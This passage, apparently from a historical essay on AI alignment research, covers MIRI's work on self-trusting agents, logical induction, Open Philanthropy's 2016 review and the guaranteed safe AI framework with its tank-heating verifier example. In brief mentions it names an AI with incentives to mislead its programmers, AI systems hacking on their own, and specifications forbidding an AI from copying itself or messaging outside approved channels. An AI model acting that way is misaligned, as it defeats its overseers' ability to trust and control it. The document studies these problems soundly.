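The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker formal system than its maker had. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no system in the series proves its own soundness. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. But the index falls by at least one with each rewrite, and the series contains nothing weaker than T₀. An agent that starts at T₇ therefore gets at most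 seven rewrites, and one that starts at T₁₀₀₀ gets at most a thousand. Each successor also has to work with less mathematics than the agent that built it, which is odd because it is meant to be smarter.

Fallenstein found a better result by requiring the agent to trust only statements that a computer could check one case at a time, such as "for every time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world up to time *t*". There is an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each proves that the next one's theorems of this form are true, so an agent can go on approving rewrites indefinitely.

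*Vingean reflection open problems*, a report from a MIRI workshop, observed that some designs had by then escaped both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but still couldn't do some fairly ordinary things. Suppose an agent short of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it down in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem but, for the usual Löbian reasons, not that the theorem is true. Most of the designs failed this test. Agents with a strict safety requirement could also end up wanting to destroy themselves because they couldn't prove that they would remain safe. Some designs avoided this only by having the agent rewrite itself whenever it examined its own code.

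In another of the problems, an agent sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent knows that its copy takes only provably safe actions, but it can't save time by copying the choice. One reader thought the agent was right not to copy. If it did, someone who could predict the agent might tell it that it was about to take some arbitrary action, and it would conclude that the action must be safe and take it. The reader wanted some particular version of the agent to have actually checked the action. The report's author then specified that the copy had decided without imitating anyone. This meets the objection, but the agent still needs a way to know how the copy decided.

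### A proof system that models itself

Most of this work was pen-and-paper mathematics. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented part of it in software. They used HOL4, a proof assistant that helps people write formal proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) and checks every step.

Fallenstein and Kumar worked with two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which they wrote their proofs, and inner HOL is a mathematical description of that logic within outer HOL. Kumar and other colleagues had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar still had to link truth in such a structure to truth in outer HOL, so they wrote a program that builds a structure in which the terms of a given statement mean the same as they do in outer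 HOL. If inner HOL proves the statement, it is true in that structure and therefore true in outer HOL, which gives a version of "if X is provable, then X".

Gödel's theorem still applies, so outer HOL needs the added assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. Inner HOL can't make the same assumption, so outer HOL is stronger, just as T₁ is stronger than T₀. The principle therefore can't justify a whole chain of successors by itself.

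Fallenstein and Kumar explain why this matters with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every version has to keep the original replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, people need to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that their conclusions are true. If an update can change the mechanism too, the same reasoning has to work again for each new version.

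Their solution, model polymorphism, counts the updates. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for *t* updates. The original system installs *v* only if it receives a proof that, for every number *t*, if there are *t* inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(*t*, *v*) is true. Suppose there are *t* + 1 of them. The step from "inner HOL proves it" to "it is true" uses one, which leaves *t* to satisfy the condition in the proof. So *v* is safe for *t* updates. Installing *v* was itself an update, so the original system is safe for *t* + 1, as long as it behaves safely until it installs *v*.

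Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover. Because the proof covers every *t*, each new version can apply the same rule to its own successor, and the requirement never gets weaker. Covering any number of updates requires assuming that there are chains of inaccessible cardinals of every finite length. These chains exist if a Mahlo cardinal does, which is a much stronger assumption but not an uncommon one in set theory.

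This was working software, with about 1,800 lines of code for the part that builds these structures and about 1,000 more for supporting proofs. But "Safe" was a placeholder that could stand for almost any relation between *t* and *v*. The paper's example is that *v* does not equal *t* + 1. Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system, and they left a self-modifying, self-verifying system to future work. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), part of the purpose was to find engineering difficulties that might not show up in theory alone. They found some, mostly because a single definition in HOL can apply to many types of object. Their next goal was to make toy models of agents inside a proof assistant.

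### Beliefs about what nobody has proved

An agent that acted only on proof could seldom act, because it would rarely have time to prove what it needed to know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies how to assign good probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. One of its examples is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of this digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

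Their alternative treats probabilities as prices on a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent on some day, traders can buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day. Very roughly, the reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader that runs in polynomial time (a standard definition of a reasonably fast program) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

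Suppose the reasoner gives a 60 per cent probability to "this program will output 0" and also to "this program will output 1". A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and pays out at most $1, since the two can't both be true. If the reasoner kept making this mistake about one program after another, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to avoid such mistakes, and it can do so before anybody has run the programs.

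Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can satisfy this criterion. The rough idea is that for any trader there are prices at which it won't trade. The algorithm combines many traders into one, adding more each day, and looks for prices the combined trader can't exploit.

They also listed 17 properties that people had wanted in such a reasoner, and proved that their algorithm has 12 of them. They had designed it to have only two, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and the other ten followed. For example, if there is no efficient way to predict a distant digit of π, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to that digit being a 7. It also learns what its current beliefs are and comes to trust its future beliefs more, while avoiding the standard paradoxes of self-reference. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor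 falsifiable* (2024) calls the method the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

None of this guarantees how good the beliefs will be by any particular day. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so a trader may exploit the reasoner for a very long time as long as its total profit stays finite. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on a finite number of days makes no difference to whether something counts as a logical inductor, so its beliefs could be nonsense for the first billion days. Operators who knew that an AI met the criterion would therefore still not know whether to trust its judgement of a plan today. The paper's algorithm has some bounds on how fast it improves, but Garrabrant and colleagues call them poor. It also uses computing power inefficiently and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. They describe the result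 as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Probabilistic reasoning might still offer a way past the Löbian obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, and an early probabilistic system by Christiano and others suffered from the procrastination paradox. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, more than a decade after MIRI took up the problem.

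### The distance to a built system

All of these results were far from a safety guarantee for any existing system. The proof-based agent of Fallenstein and Soares makes one observation and takes one action. Its designers must give it a mathematical definition of EU, which contains essentially everything it knows about the world and everything it is supposed to want. Writing that definition would require solving much of the world-model problem and specifying the right goal. Even if the agent could approve an endless line of successors, people would know only that each did at least as well as its fallback according to EU.

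Fallenstein and Soares said it was unrealistic for an agent to reason about its environment through formal logic. They studied the case because they expected similar problems in more realistic designs, and the procrastination paradox gives some support to this expectation. But applying any of these results to a real AI would have required showing that it reasons the way the theory describes. Nobody had a way to show this for a large neural network, whose reasoning its own developers can't follow.

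## Open Philanthropy's doubts and MIRI's reply

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Few people were clearly qualified to advise on the decision, because MIRI worked outside academia and its questions often fell between the established subfields of computer science. Open Philanthropy therefore organised its own extensive review of the research.

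### The 2016 review

MIRI sent five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All five belonged to HRAD. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's proof system that models itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have collaborated on.

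The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all machine learning researchers. Two of the four advisers reviewed each written paper, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Logical induction got less scrutiny because MIRI had not yet written it up and asked for confidentiality. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would help make advanced AI safer. At the end, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to compare impressions.

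On the whole, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the combined output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time.

The advisers also generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It called its judgement of the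 agenda's potential "particularly tentative" because some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them well.

### A good paper on a doubtful problem

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception to the lukewarm reception. Its outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it takes both a deep knowledge of logic and the skill to build complicated software. The reviewer called the results an important milestone towards the formal analysis of systems that have some understanding of themselves. But Fallenstein and Kumar had no real self-updating program to try the method on, and they did not seem to have built a checker inside HOL that could run on the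 proofs such a program would receive.

Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers reviewed the same paper, and both were more impressed by the work than by the problem it addressed. One said it looked like the most impressive MIRI research they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected AI agents to reason mainly by heuristics and to use logic only where it was useful. The other rated it about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed. They found its assumptions somewhat less plausible than usual, but thought the case for its relevance was significantly stronger than usual if those assumptions held. They also thought it likely that developers would have to train systems to reason well, and that the systems' reliability would be "ultimately an empirical question".

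Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that heuristics do not remove the problem. A heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work very well either, so designers need to know what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that fails. One adviser was satisfied with simply adding enough axioms to cover a fixed number of successors. Soares replied that MIRI did not plan to run such agents, and hoped the obstacle would reveal something more basic missing from theories of reasoning.

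The two sides were closer on the larger question than the reviews suggest. The adviser who expected reliability to be an empirical matter also thought that people were unlikely to understand, in any strongly principled way, how practical AI systems reason. Soares agreed that this was the default. He guessed that they really disagreed about how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human AI without such understanding, and how much basic research could change the kind of AI that people build first. He thought alignment would be harder, and the course of AI easier to change, than the advisers did, and reading a paper about higher-order logic could not settle either point.

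### Two papers and what came of them

The reviewers were more critical of the two finished papers on logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them, such as when two claims can't both be true. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about learning from patterns, such as the frequencies of digits in π, when some answers take a very long time to arrive.

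One outside reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area and called MIRI's researchers smart, but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another found several problems in the proof of a lemma that the online learning paper's main theorem depended on. The reviewer suspected that the proof was fixable with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's three authors, then posted clarifications.

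The reviewer also asked why the paper did not use a standard method of averaging several predictors' forecasts, with more weight on those that have done well. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make this method fail. In the example, a fair coin determines how a run of predictions will turn out. By the end of the run, the method gives one answer a probability close to 1, when it should still treat the coin as fair.

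An adviser's more basic criticism was that *Inductive Coherence* guarantees only what a reasoner will eventually get right. The same criticism applies to logical induction. The adviser thought this was the wrong goal for safety, because a system that misses some pattern can be perfectly safe if it accurately estimates its own uncertainty. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but expected the machine learning community to do it anyway.

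Soares also agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own. He found it interesting that the simplest ways of respecting logic and of learning from patterns turned out to conflict, and that attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable, but said that result made it more confident than the reviewers were that the earlier papers were steps in the right direction.

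### Half a million dollars, with strong reservations

In the end, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for the year, the largest grant MIRI had received, and said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant. Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 to signal accurately that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to endorse it to the point of meeting its full needs.

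Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it might have misjudged the research. MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did, and Christiano, who had thought about them longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. If the work was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to notice. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers in the field and a wider range of approaches, and hoped MIRI's new machine learning agenda might turn out better. It credited MIRI with describing in depth, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right values. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review, though it said this would not have justified the full amount.

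Open Philanthropy's reservations went beyond the research itself. It believed that MIRI had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem by communicating undiplomatically. It also worried that only one member of MIRI's staff, the recently hired Taylor, had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

### Dewey restates the case

Dewey wrote about HRAD again in July 2017, in an essay giving his own views. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of his draft, and he thought it very likely that some of his judgements would prove mistaken. He and others at Open Philanthropy had spent over 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for HRAD, but the results did not persuade them or seem to capture what MIRI believed. He therefore used a simpler argument instead.

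1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers who lack such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe.

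This argument doesn't depend on any particular way an AI might fail. Dewey compared HRAD to basic science, which starts from a feeling that nobody has properly explained something and has an outstanding record of finding truths people could not have predicted. He thought such knowledge could also support engineering by giving people a language for stating guarantees and helping them design better tests.

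Soares called this a decent summary but reworded the third step to say that many mistakes that seem small early in the design process can make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. His example was the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special zero character instead of storing its length at the start. A program can miss the end of the text and run on into other parts of the computer's memory, which is still a major source of security flaws decades later.

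Soares thought a serious flaw in an advanced AI would most likely mean that the system just didn't work. It might also be so obviously misaligned that nobody would think of deploying it. If a safety-conscious team failed, he expected it to get stuck at one of these points, perhaps knowing that its system was misaligned but unable to fix it in a reasonable time. This argument is less dramatic than Dewey's version, and perhaps more plausible, because it doesn't require minor mistakes to lead straight to disaster. But it also leaves more room for people to learn from early failures, which was one of Dewey's reasons for doubting that they needed HRAD.

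Dewey and Soares also had trouble agreeing on what HRAD was meant to prevent. Soares said that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that were easy to foresee, but then said that it did not study logical uncertainty with any concrete failure in mind, which confused Dewey. Soares explained that MIRI did have many predictable failures in mind, such as a system that has incentives to mislead its programmers. It expected a general understanding of how an AI reasons to help with many of them at once, so open problems seldom matched failures one to one.

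Dewey accepted much of MIRI's case. He agreed that AIXI and standard decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had some description of what it was doing that made them confident it was aligned. He wanted this assurance too, but doubted that HRAD would provide it.

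### Would the theory apply to real systems?

Dewey understood HRAD as a search for complete sets of axioms, chosen because they are desirable in themselves or because of what follows from them. He found no case of anyone using such axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided the problem. AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction came closest to what MIRI wanted, but neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for.

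He also thought a finished theory might not apply in practice. It might demand so much computing power that engineers would have to approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. The theory might also describe a system correctly without being useful. For example, a neural network that learns to predict its inputs could perhaps be described as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, but this might not help anyone understand how the network works or predict when it will fail. Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems at roughly 25 per cent, and much of that estimate came from the possibility that those systems would not look much like the AI of 2017.

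Soares thought AIXI was the wrong precedent. He argued that it had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching a tree of possible moves, and the combination adds little for someone who knows the parts. He pointed instead to theorists like Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl. Machine learning researchers find it useful to justify their methods in Bayesian terms, he argued, and a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably be useful in a similar way.

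These precedents are stronger than AIXI, but they support a less ambitious goal. Bayesian probability helps people design and criticise parts of a system without completely describing how the system reasons. A commenter on the essay suggested that HRAD might work like temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes share data. They can state a requirement precisely, such as that a process waiting for a resource will eventually get it, and then check the design against it. Temporal logic doesn't cover the user interface or how much memory the program needs. Dewey found the comparison interesting.

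He also proposed a way to get evidence about HRAD's value. AlphaGo already does something like reasoning under logical uncertainty, since the rules of Go determine the value of each position but calculating it would take too much computation. If MIRI's theory could show how AlphaGo might fail, that would count in HRAD's favour.

### Would other researchers have noticed?

Dewey would have expected more AI researchers to support HRAD if it were very promising. He counted the 2016 reviews against it, but he also considered whether the lack of support had social causes. MIRI wrote in an unusual style and worked outside academia, and he believed philosophers had neglected its excellent work on decision theory for such reasons.

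Dewey still thought that social reasons didn't explain the lack of interest in HRAD. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's, which they would have been less likely to do if they were prejudiced. Other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to make an AI accept correction, had attracted academic researchers, including Stuart Russell. Dewey probably gave the most weight to the opinion of Open Philanthropy's own advisers, because he knew them well and believed they understood the alignment problem.

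Nine years later, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo strongly criticised this reasoning in *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo, who now works on agent foundations himself, accused Dewey of deferring to the taste of people who did not yet take the risk from advanced AI seriously. The accusation may be fair to some of the outside reviewers, but not to the advisers. As MIRI noted at the time, all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine learning systems might cause accidents.

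A commenter on Dewey's essay had made a better objection in 2017. All four advisers, the commenter said, either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, so they might share a blind spot. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, it did not seem to have consulted similarly sceptical advisers, and two of its usual advisers worked there. Someone else replied that it would have been hard to find anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning.

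### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey's last objection was that another approach, "learning to reason from humans", looked better. Developers would directly train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. Most machine learning systems instead learn to make decisions as a side effect of learning to do something else, such as getting a high score. Under Dewey's proposal, a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would individually endorse. He also wanted systems to notice when they were in an unfamiliar situation or might do serious harm, and then to act cautiously and consult people more.

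Christiano, whose writing Dewey mostly drew on, had argued that such a system wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgement, since even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. A system with a roughly correct idea of what people want would ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would let it improve that idea over time. Christiano compared the behaviours that are good enough to a massive crater with the right behaviour in the middle, and said developers only have to land somewhere inside it.

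Dewey thought this approach would also cope better with unforeseen problems. HRAD would require researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building the system, whereas a system that learned from people could also pick up their rules of thumb and sanity checks. If something like HRAD did turn out to be necessary, he thought researchers who were looking for signs of this would probably learn it from some early failure. He admitted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems, when it could be too late.

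Some readers wondered whether Christiano's approach looked promising only because fewer people had examined it. They also worried that an AI limited to reasoning that people approved of would lose out to rivals without this limit. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code for them. He added that many of their difficulties would also arise for MIRI. For example, Solomonoff's method and logical induction have reliability problems much like those of machine learning.

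Another reader suggested that only logic and mathematics could reduce the risk of catastrophe to nearly zero. Dewey answered that every approach he knew of, including HRAD, would fall well short of proof. In all of them, he said, researchers were looking for an explanation of why a design should be aligned, and enough theory and experiment to believe that the actual system matched it. He accepted that successful work on HRAD would make it easier to cover part of this gap with formal arguments.

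### From 20 per cent to 10

Dewey first imagined that HRAD had matured and that researchers had done relatively little other work on alignment. In that case, he put the chance that HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 per cent, because he doubted that the theory would apply and few people advocated it. But he was about 75 per cent confident that some other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, was more promising, and taking this into account lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent. In effect, he expected other research to make HRAD unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise have helped.

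Dewey went no lower because he respected MIRI's judgement. Its researchers had thought carefully about these risks for a long time, and some were far more optimistic about HRAD than he was. He thought it would be wrong to give their view only a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

A 10 per cent chance was enough for Dewey to want someone to do the work. He thought other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could use money at once. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and HRAD attracted few such people. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep gathering evidence, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to expand. One reader replied that a topic with a 10 per cent chance of being instrumental in humanity's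 survival should have every available researcher. This would follow if those researchers had nothing better to work on, but Dewey thought they had more useful work to do.

### One good review

Three months later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual rate of $1.25 million was two and a half times that of the first grant and not far below the level Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. The main reason for the new grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

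On balance, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like too strong an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

A funder willing to back long shots can reasonably let one enthusiastic review outweigh many others, because it needs to know how likely a very good outcome is, and the average opinion is a poor guide to that. Selection is still a problem, since the more experts a funder consults, the more likely it is to find an enthusiast. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally offer a research group a comparable grant on the strength of such a review alone, and that the review mattered because of everything else it already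 valued in MIRI.

### What the reviews could show

Before the 2016 reviews came in, Soares predicted they would be unfavourable. He gave an 8 per cent chance that outside reviewers would think the online learning paper good on its own, and 20 per cent for *Inductive Coherence*. MIRI said the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they discussed the work much more than they had time for.

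If MIRI was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a bad review multiplies the odds against real progress by the probability of a bad review without progress, divided by the probability of one with progress. If reviewers were certain to dislike worthless work, and had a 92 per cent chance of disliking the online learning paper even if MIRI was making progress, a bad review would multiply the odds by only 1 / 0.92, or about 1.09. For *Inductive Coherence*, the figure is 1 / 0.80, or 1.25. By the same reasoning, a good review would have been strong evidence of progress, as long as experts seldom praise worthless work.

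These numbers depend on MIRI's own forecast, and a research group can always say that outsiders won't appreciate its work. The forecast would protect MIRI from criticism but leave funders with little to rely on except their trust in its researchers. Open Philanthropy saw this difficulty but found no compelling alternative to add to what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI's staff. It could perhaps have chosen the papers better, since it left out *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, the only paper MIRI had submitted that was written with academic readers in mind.

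Yudkowsky distrusted the reviews for a different reason. In comments that Open Philanthropy saw beforehand, he wrote that where MIRI's solution to a problem looked hard, its researchers were still "flailing around". He expected the techniques that would eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, which a reviewer might think anybody could have come up with. On this view, the difficulty of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which had impressed its reviewers most, was not a sign that the paper would matter.

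The reviews were a good way to find faults in a proof and judge how many people could have done the work, and they could show whether outsiders understood its point. But they were a poor way to measure progress in a long-range programme, since two papers that even MIRI did not find compelling on their own had led to its best-received result. They also could not establish whether AI developers would ever need the theory, the question on which Open Philanthropy and MIRI most disagreed.

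### The forecasts in 2026

Ten years after the review, the most capable AI systems are products of deep learning. In the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that events have vindicated Christiano's idea of "prosaic" advanced AI, meaning AI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought HRAD was especially unlikely to help in this case, and so far they have been right. Soares had also hoped basic research could change the kind of AI that came first, but it did not.

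Dewey's 10 per cent is harder to score because it was his credence that HRAD would help if it reached a high level of maturity, and it never did. Ngo still hopes to use a theory of intelligence to align neural networks built without one, and thinks Christiano's framing of the choice wrongly ruled this out. Others who know the field well are less hopeful. A commenter on *What just happened?*, who had contributed an early result to agent foundations, saw little connection between this work and the AI systems now in development, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

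Dewey's preferred approach has had mixed results. Developers widely use human feedback to train language models, and Christiano was right that AI systems would be good at predicting what people approve of long before they became catastrophically dangerous. But this training usually rewards answers that people like, which falls well short of checking each step of the reasoning. Ngo argues that the engineering work soon became disconnected from the more ambitious proposals for supervising AI that had inspired it.

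Some researchers now find the results reassuring. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple, the first-named author of the GS AI paper, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But the article warns that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Ngo cites cases of AI systems hacking on their own as evidence that technical safety work has not gone as well as some people think.

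Ngo also believes that Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI far more money in 2016, because MIRI had seen the risk so early. Wei Dai disagreed in the comments. He thought MIRI was still planning to have a small team build a self-improving AI, and that more money would have paid for an attempt. Ngo replied that the first step in this plan was to solve agent foundations, so if the research failed, the plan would fail safely.

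MIRI's leaders eventually decided that their research programme had failed. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, so outsiders could no longer assess them as Open Philanthropy had done. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described working on "nondisclosed-by-default" research that combined mathematics with programming, and warned that there were many questions about it he couldn't answer. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had grown pessimistic by 2020, later said they felt that their past work on alignment had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to make it MIRI's focus. They had not become more hopeful about Dewey's alternative either. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.

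## The case for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, as MIRI turned from research to public communication, Dalrymple and colleagues published the GS AI paper, which made a new case for formal assurance. They wanted dangerous AI to meet the standards that already apply to aircraft and nuclear power plants, whose makers must show that the risk of a serious failure is below a stated level. Developers of the most capable AI systems can't show this today because they rely mainly on testing.

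Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, used bridges to explain the aim in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. According to Ammann, about a quarter of the bridges standing in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now say that a particular bridge has less than one chance in a million of collapsing in the next decade, provided its load does not exceed a certain weight. They can state that probability and its condition because they have a model of how the bridge carries its load. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, wanted similar statements about an AI that plans power grid operations, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a plan takes the grid outside its tolerances.

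Goldhaber traced the paper to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Dalrymple, Tegmark, Bengio and others realised that their separate research plans were converging. They agreed on the main components of a guarantee but not on how to build them, so the paper describes a family of approaches.

### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition allows a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models, and the same options for specifications. People who don't know which model is right can therefore keep several and ask for a guarantee that accounts for all of them.

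An appendix to the paper treats the system as a tuple of a policy π, a world model W, a specification S and a verifier V. In a simple version, they have the following types:

- π takes the history of observations so far and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action.
- W takes a policy and returns a probability distribution over trajectories, where a trajectory is a whole course of events. If the model leaves something open without giving it a probability, W returns a set of distributions.
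- S takes a trajectory and returns 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't.
- V takes π, W and S and returns a number p, together with evidence that the probability of an unacceptable trajectory is at most p.

The guarantee is then P(S = 0) ≤ p, with the probability calculated in W(π). It doesn't describe how π works internally. It also doesn't directly cover the real world, because V checks only the model.

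The world model in this definition, W, is separate from the AI. Ammann explained that the framework doesn't depend on whether a language model has a model of the world somewhere in its network, a question researchers often debate. People build W to state and check the specification, and the AI may use a different model or none. W needs only enough detail to determine whether the specification holds.

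A specification is usually more limited than a description of good behaviour. It can simply forbid some outcomes, such as an AI copying itself to other computers or sending messages outside certain channels, whereas a reward function ranks outcomes from better to worse.

### A tank of water

A simple example shows how the components fit together. A tank of water starts at 70 degrees, and an AI decides how many times to run the heater. In the world model, each run adds between 1 and 3 degrees. The specification is that the temperature must never go above 90.

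Suppose the AI proposes a plan with six heating steps. The verifier adds the largest possible rise at each step and gets 70 + 6 × 3 = 88, so it approves the plan. For a plan with seven steps, the worst case is 91, so it rejects the plan. The AI might have found its plan by careful reasoning, by copying an old manual or by guessing, or it might have been trying to overheat the tank. The verifier gives the same result in every case because it checks only the number of steps.

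This guarantee is a proof, which is a strict standard. It can't cover the seven-step plan, even though seven steps would overheat the tank only if nearly every one added close to 3 degrees. The model gives a range of temperature rises but no probabilities, so the verifier can't calculate how likely that is. If engineers also know that every rise between 1 and 3 degrees is equally likely and that the steps are independent, the verifier can offer weaker kinds of guarantee for that plan.

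One is a sound bound, a figure that the true risk cannot exceed. If any of the seven steps adds 2 degrees or less, the total rise is at most 2 + 6 × 3 = 20 degrees and the tank stays within its limit. The tank can overheat only if all seven steps add more than 2 degrees, and the chance of that is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. This bound is correct but very loose, since the exact risk is 1 in 645,120. An operator who accepts a risk of 1 in 100 could approve the plan using the loose bound, but one who accepts only 1 in 100,000 would need a tighter bound.

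The verifier could also simulate the plan many times and count how often the tank overheats. This estimate converges, meaning that it gets arbitrarily close to the true risk with enough runs. But after 100,000 runs, the verifier would most likely have seen no overheating and would estimate the risk at zero. A converging estimate is therefore much more useful if people also know how fast it converges.

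Using probabilities makes the guarantee more permissive, but also makes it depend on the rises being independent. If a faulty heater makes all the rises large at once, they are no longer independent, and the figures of 1 in 128 and 1 in 645,120 are both wrong. The proof for six steps still holds because it does not require independence.

### How strong each component is

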